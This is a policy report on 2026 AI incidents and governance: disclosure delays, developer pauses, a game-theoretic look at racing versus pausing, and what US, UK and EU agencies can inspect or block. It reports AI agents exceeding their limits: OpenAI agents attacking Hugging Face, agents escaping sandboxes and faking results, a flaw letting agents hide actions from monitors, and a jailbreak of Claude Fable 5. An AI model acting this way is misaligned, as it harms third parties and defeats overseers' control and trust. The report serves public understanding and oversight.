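Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When it found out, its chief executive said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without "malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint and that questions about liability were likely. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended, and no person intended this attack.

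California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company without the knowledge of their developer, OpenAI. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the rule had covered the attack, the public would not have found out much sooner, since OpenAI admitted its role ten days after the break-in. But OpenAI would have been required to tell the state.

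Other officials acted later. In the last week of August, about six weeks after the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and several other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The Federal Trade Commission also has an inquiry into the AI industry. These steps can lead to penalties but are not themselves penalties. The more immediate consequences came from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its model training, and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

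Officials used their strongest language about the mildest case, the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, which was less than a week old, took this on as its first case and described the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. It demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone affected and make good any damage. It said that every AI company had to disclose incidents at once and cooperate with the authorities, and that this process "is not optional". But its statement named no penalty for a company that does not comply.

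A week later the task force's leaders repeated that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. A reporting system could still shorten the delays considerably if companies use it. It would have helped with the nine days in Philadelphia, but it could not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip.

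### The incidents nobody has counted

The incidents on public record fit the claim that people act too late better than the claim that nobody acts. Hugging Face acted quickly and well, and OpenAI did act in the end. People seem to act too late particularly when the affected party can't detect the intrusion itself. However, these cases are all public because somebody chose to disclose them or a victim noticed and spoke up, which biases the record in several ways.

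A company that searches its old records will find incidents and look more careless than one that never searches. Anthropic appears three times in the second half of the table partly because it spent months rereading transcripts, so judging companies by their number of incidents would punish behaviour that regulators should want. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These cases cover more than break-ins, but they suggest that the well-known incidents are a small part of the total.

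The delays in the table are probably too short as well, because recent incidents that are slow to be disclosed are missing from it. The table stops in early December, and an incident from mid-August 2026 that takes 150 days to emerge won't become public until January 2027.

Other missing information would make the responders look better. If an engineer stops an agent within a minute, the public may never hear of it, so a developer that does this every week may get no credit. An intelligence agency might also have warned a company in secret. UK AISI's figure is unusually helpful because it includes the number of runs. Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs is a rate others can compare with their own, whereas "one breach in May" could come from a hundred tests or a million.

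Even in a biased sample, one case is enough to show that a leading developer can overlook an attack by its own agents, or that a victim can stop such an attack without the developer's help. But the sample can't show how often either happens or which company is the most careful.

### The cryptography discoveries

AI companies have also had to decide whom to tell about discoveries that could be dangerous if misused. The most important so far concern cryptography, the mathematics used to keep card payments and private messages secret and to check that electronic signatures are genuine.

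In July, Anthropic published two results by its model Mythos. After 60 hours of work, Mythos improved the best-known attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that is a candidate for a new US standard, effectively halving the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos also made the best theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the most closely studied encryption methods, 200 to 800 times faster. Researchers often study weakened versions to see how much safety margin the full version has. According to CyberScoop, the AES attack would need more than 400 octillion messages to work, and it doesn't affect the full version that protects everyday software.

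Anthropic handled these results much as security researchers usually do. It told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated publication with a mailing list run by NIST, the US standards agency. The people who could fix the problem heard first, and other cryptographers could then check the work.

Events in the week of 30 November were much harder to follow. That Monday, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. The finding could eventually matter for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic and outside cryptographers agreed it had little practical effect for now.

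On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, and warned of a "significant threat". Late that night, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies jointly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026), a Reuters account in The Korea Times, reports that some cryptographers concluded there must be at least one undisclosed discovery, since Anthropic's finding on Monday seemed too minor to explain the alarm. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed on something he could not yet fully describe. When asked what was vulnerable, he said to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography,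 two very widely used methods. Reuters could not establish whether he was right, or what the companies had found.

The NSA issued a second, much calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that they reached this assessment after consulting technology companies.

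After members of its AI task force met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, the White House said on 3 December that those present had "reiterated the government's assessment", CNA reported. The meeting put the companies in an odd position, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the urgent appeal only the night before.

Reuters could not reconcile the two official statements, and the agencies did not answer its questions. The statements may be compatible. Arab News quotes fuller wording in which the NSA calls the discoveries a significant threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A weakness that takes years to exploit would be serious for diplomatic information that must stay secret for decades, but almost irrelevant to a card payment made today. The British and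 German authorities also saw no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency kept its advice to complete early migration by January 2031, and its chief technology officer said that about 70% of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

The assessment deserves more weight than a company's opinion of its own product, because the NSA employs many cryptographers who can judge such a discovery. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may not want every weakness fixed. And nobody outside the group can check the reasoning while the discoveries stay secret. The group has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a working attack would help criminals before everyone else could upgrade. Even so, the partial disclosure did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low on the Thursday, while investors and security staff tried to guess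 from an executive's posts what they needed to fix.

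## Can AI companies be relied on to restrain themselves?

Several developers overlooked serious trouble in their own systems in 2026, but only developers can stop a training run within hours, and they need no warrant or court order to do it. When OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it immediately halted the frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. Its engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. An outside inspector would have had to find out what those workloads were before starting such a review.

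Developers also see each new model first and can test it in ways that customers can't. In September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. A government agency could have ordered this exercise but would have needed OpenAI's models, computers and staff to run it.

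A company with access to its own training runs may not monitor all of them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training job in which a model used tools. The company now wants an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. SmarterX reports that this will take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is a large share to devote to safety if rivals devote less.

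### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework is supposed to establish when a developer will stop, before it has a product to launch. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer can't go further until certain safeguards are in place. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments. One of its examples is a model that knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon.

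The "then" part involves a lot of judgement. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, it needed protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relied on other safeguards. It judged that the safeguards together were sufficient, but a more cautious company could have seen the same figures and waited.

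The developer can also change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, the same month it found that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had good reasons to do so after the summer's events, but a company can just as easily loosen its own rules, as Anthropic had done six months earlier.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

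Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

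Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes another argument from Anthropic's new policy, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. This is a reasonable worry, because if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the most capable models. But almost any developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals. A company that accepts the argument will pause mainly when it would lose little by doing so, whereas Anthropic's old promise to pause also applied when rivals were close behind.

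Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Many also expected the company to now make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

The policy has also become harder to keep track of. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five between 24 February and 8 July. Anyone who relies on the policy has to keep checking which version applies, though frequent updates make sense in a fast-moving field.

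### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down later in the year, and by more than sceptics expected. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks. Fortune reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its big run on 28 August, after tightening security. It had also told the White House that it would delay its Astra model. A White House official described that delay as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

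Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Fortune that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies deciding case by case.

OpenAI's next pause illustrates his complaint. It began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, but that OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. A rival that had paused in solidarity could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed training.

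METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

OpenAI also gave up a product launch. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is better evidence of restraint than a training pause, because OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. But the loss was probably modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

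Anthropic then delayed its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, so that it would more reliably do what its developers intend. He called six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

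Anthropic used the delay to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

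Anthropic's delay is the most impressive of these pauses because Amodei says no incident prompted it, whereas OpenAI's two training pauses followed security failures that it needed to repair anyway. But outsiders can't easily check a delay measured against a company's private plans. None of the pauses has yet lasted long enough to let a rival take a clear lead, so while they are good evidence that developers will stop for weeks, they provide very little evidence about whether developers would stop for a year if safety required it.

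### A race between two companies

A longer pause would depend much more on what rivals do. Suppose two companies must each choose between pausing and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table gives two sets of invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better for the company.

| What the companies do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
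| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |

In the first game, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Economists say that racing "dominates" and call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing.

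A penalty can help. If a regulator takes *p* away from any company that races, a company that races gets 4 − *p* when its rival pauses and 2 − *p* when its rival races. Pausing is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. If the regulator catches only one racer in four, the penalty has to be above 4 to have the same effect.

Companies may also keep to a pause if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose again every few months, and once one of them breaks a joint pause, both race forever. The company that breaks the pause gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. It therefore benefits only if it expects less than one further round on average. If recursive self-improvement is close, the threat of a permanent race may not deter a company, because it may think the next model will decide the race.

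The second game is easier to solve. Pausing is now the best reply to a rival that pauses (4 against 3), while racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (2 against 1). If *q* is the probability that the rival pauses, the average payoff is 1 + 3*q* for pausing and 2 + *q* for racing. A company should therefore pause whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause, so enough assurance about the rival makes a fine unnecessary.

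A promise to pause provides little assurance on its own, because a company that secretly planned to race would make the same promise as an honest one. Getting its rival to pause would raise its own payoff from 2 to 3. Each company therefore has to be able to check what the other is doing. If both can, a joint pause can hold without further enforcement.

### Which game are the companies in?

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI is now speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly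 reduce the risk.

He proposes outside evaluators working inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. His warning about a commercially driven "race to the bottom" fits the first game. But he also says that developers would not lose their commercial advantage by coordinating their pace, which fits the second. Anthropic similarly argued in a June report, summarised by Fudan University, that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause with effective verification.

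The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed frontier AI development needed to be paced and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve.

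Their essay describes the second game almost exactly. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. A company that believes this should prefer a joint pause to winning the race.

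Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, effectively describes a third game, in which a careful company gains by slowing down regardless of what its rivals do. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he argues users don't want agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, is even less interested in a slowdown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him as saying AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

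Zuckerberg is right about faults that customers notice. A company whose assistant deletes the wrong files will lose business whether or not a regulator exists. But customers have much less reason to leave when the harm falls on strangers, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Liability gives companies some reason to prevent such harm, but only up to the amount they can pay, and a court can't undo a catastrophe.

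Amodei believes competition can also reward safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the two-company example, this would raise the payoff for pausing. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls this a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

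The companies' statements are weak evidence about which game they are in, because a company in the first game would also benefit from persuading its rivals to pause. Their behaviour is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without a binding promise from the other, which neither would do if pausing alone were always the worse choice. However, they may have done so only because the pauses were short. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not stop a company from using a powerful model internally to build the next one.

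The two leading companies may well be in the second game with each other, but they have other rivals. If a single racer is enough to spoil a pause, and a company has four rivals who decide independently, each rival must be about 84% likely to pause for the chance that all four do to reach 50%. Verification therefore gets harder with every new developer, and it won't persuade a developer that prefers racing, which has to face a penalty instead.

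Competition from China makes an agreement to pause even harder. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even if every American developer joined a pause, they could not keep it up for long without losing their lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation rather than wait for an international deal.

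### Would the rules suit the companies that ask for them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. In his second essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the general pace of development. His plan would let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous, according to UA.News. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

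Critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. Talk of a dangerously powerful product can also impress investors as well as regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay appeared. Quartz had described an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement".

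Rules can also protect a leading company directly, because a large developer can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. A limit on how fast every developer may advance also preserves the leader's lead, while a ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a ceiling. But its preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and a company that helps choose the measure may choose one that makes its own models look good. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity results despite their commercial sensitivity, so others can at least check them.

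Amodei's defenders have a fairly good answer. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly said regulation should place fewer burdens on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. He also thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws than a federal bill in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would probably want the opposite on both points. Companies that oppose a coordinated slowdown have interests too. Meta wants room to compete, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies race each other.

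A law can still look strict while requiring very little. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. He worries that companies could send the government one document and follow another, and he doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A developer that drafts its own limit will know how to stay just below it, so legislators should have someone outside the industry write the thresholds, even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

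## What can government agencies see, test and stop today?

People outside the industry who set a threshold have to understand the models, and whoever enforces it has to be able to inspect a model and stop its release. The United States, Britain and the EU can each do part of this. Britain has a well-funded testing institute that cannot block a release. The EU has a law written for the purpose and a small team to apply it. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and in June 2026 it forced one of them to withdraw a model by using export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

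| | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand information? | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, when investigating under general laws. CAISI may only ask | UK AISI may only ask. Other bodies' powers: unknown | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Who may test a model before release? | CAISI, if the developer agrees | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | The AI Office. Whether it has done so yet: unknown |
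| Who may block a model? | The Commerce Department, by restricting foreigners' access | Not UK AISI. Other bodies' powers: unknown | The Commission, within the EU market |
| Staff | CAISI: number unknown, but less than a third of UK AISI's | UK AISI: number unknown | 36 in the unit that evaluates models, plus a panel of 60 outside experts |
| Yearly budget | CAISI: $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | UK AISI: roughly $80–90 million | Unknown |

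UK AISI's budget is an estimate based on two comparisons with CAISI's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a federal loan, which brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million this year, and puts UK AISI's at almost six times that amount.

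### Two testing institutes

According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, CAISI's small staff is widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them.

CAISI has received $10 million a year for the past three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic raised about 8,000 times that amount on the stock market in one day in November. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". The committee has backed a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, but its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI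 will eventually need closer to $100 million.

The administration also made CAISI's work harder in 2026. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because it disliked Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head.

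The Associated Press also reported that month, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

The example of UK AISI may support the second group's view. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These connections seem to help. Transformer finds that UK AISI has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington, and that it works with the national cybersecurity agency and contributes to regulation. Being close to political leaders is riskier for CAISI because it no longer publishes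 its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened them.

UK AISI's results are also easier to see. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several weaknesses that UK AISI found, as does Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Neither document lists any found by CAISI. This is decent evidence that UK AISI is good at its job, but weaker evidence that CAISI is bad at it, since CAISI may have reported findings that the companies left out.

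UK AISI has shown that a government can hire people able to find faults in the best models. Money probably explains part of its lead over CAISI. But UK AISI can't make a developer fix those faults or delay a launch, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse it access to the next model. UK AISI's July test also showed that skilled staff can lose control of agents.

Some problems with testing would remain even with more money. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely they act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved what agents did while carrying out a task.

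### How the US government stopped Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Both use the same underlying model, but only a limited group could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

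The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

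Anthropic had a product to defend, so its description of the jailbreak as harmless calls for some caution. But even if the danger was real, it is odd that one part of the US government pulled Fable after the launch when another part had already had a chance to raise the alarm. In the weeks before the launch, the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards, along with UK AISI and several private organisations. The testers spent thousands of hours in total, and none found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

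The testers seem to have had little influence on the decision. Officials briefed Fall on the model's technical abilities, and his office apparently tested it days before the order. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

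On 26 June, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

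In the Fable case, a government agency sent a letter and a leading developer withdrew its newest product from all users within hours, which no independent evaluator could have achieved. The case refutes the claim that no outside institution will act against a model.

But the order had large gaps as a way of dealing with a dangerous model. It restricted foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could keep using Fable inside the company. It also did nothing about training. These gaps would matter for a model trying to escape from its developer's computers, though not much for a jailbreak.

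Anthropic objected mostly to the process. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It also warned that if officials pulled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop, because no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. A company in Anthropic's position would say this whether or not the order was justified, but developers can't comply in advance with an unwritten standard.

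### Which federal bodies can compel an answer?

Washington has set up several new bodies and agreements since the summer, and most of them can't force a company to do anything.

| Body or measure | Its job | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies promise controls and audits | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president and coordinates agencies | Not by itself |
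| Justice Department task force | Coordinates investigations and prosecutions | Yes, through the department's prosecutors |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Examines the AI industry | Yes, it can demand documents and sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires safety plans and incident reports | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking that nobody intended. An internal team should then check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. President Trump called the accord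 morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign it.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but they only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement reported by CNA. These dates make the accord easier to check, but they don't settle how much an auditor must be allowed to see or what happens to a company that misses a date.

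The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to make its recommendations. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The group answers to Trump and Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Kupor could be useful if the government decides to hire many more AI experts.

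Under the charter, the Force will review the risks of AI and the existing channels for reporting incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the Force will also recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That wording suggests the Force is unlikely to ask Congress for the power to block releases. Stan reports that the Force has also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

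MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants Americans to see the government as "the cop on the beat". The Force has no enforcement powers of its own, but some of its leaders run agencies that do. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and can take a company to court. Ferguson's two jobs could conflict, because he may have to decide whether to sue an AI company while he helps to lead a group whose declared purpose is to keep America ahead in AI.

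The Justice Department can do more than any of the others once it suspects a crime, because its prosecutors can issue subpoenas and bring charges. Its AI task force, which includes the FBI, grew out of a 13 October memo and became public on 5 November. The memo is mostly about foreign states, criminal groups, fraudsters and others who misuse AI or attack American AI companies. It also lets the task force ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI case, bring charges or settle. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

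New York's RAISE Act covers some of what federal law leaves out. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are trivial amounts for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars. The reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the definition of an incident may matter more, since California's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

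### Is existing law enough?

Clayton thinks the country already has most of the law it needs. He argued in September that consumer-protection law, product-liability law, the Justice Department and other agencies can together deal with harm from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he also rejected a pause, because other countries would keep going. He compared AI to aviation, saying the government had promoted that industry and its safety at the same time.

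Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, agrees that existing law applies to AI companies, but she wants officials to use it much more aggressively. Asianet Newsable's *No AI exemption from existing laws, says former FTC Chair Lina Khan* reports her argument that a company may be committing an "unfair or deceptive" practice, which the FTC can already punish, if it releases an AI tool without adequate ways to catch a rogue agent. She notes that some state attorneys general are considering whether companies and their executives could be criminally liable for what their models do. She also supports new rules, as long as nobody uses the debate about them as an excuse to ignore existing ones.

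Khan is probably right that officials could do more right away without a new law, but the laws she and Clayton mention mostly apply after something has gone wrong. They don't let officials examine a model before release or tell a developer to wait. When the administration wanted to stop Fable, it had to use an export law.

Clayton's aviation comparison also partly weakens his argument, because the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and no agency does anything similar for frontier models. By mid-October, he was considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, which suggests he sees at least one gap in the present rules.

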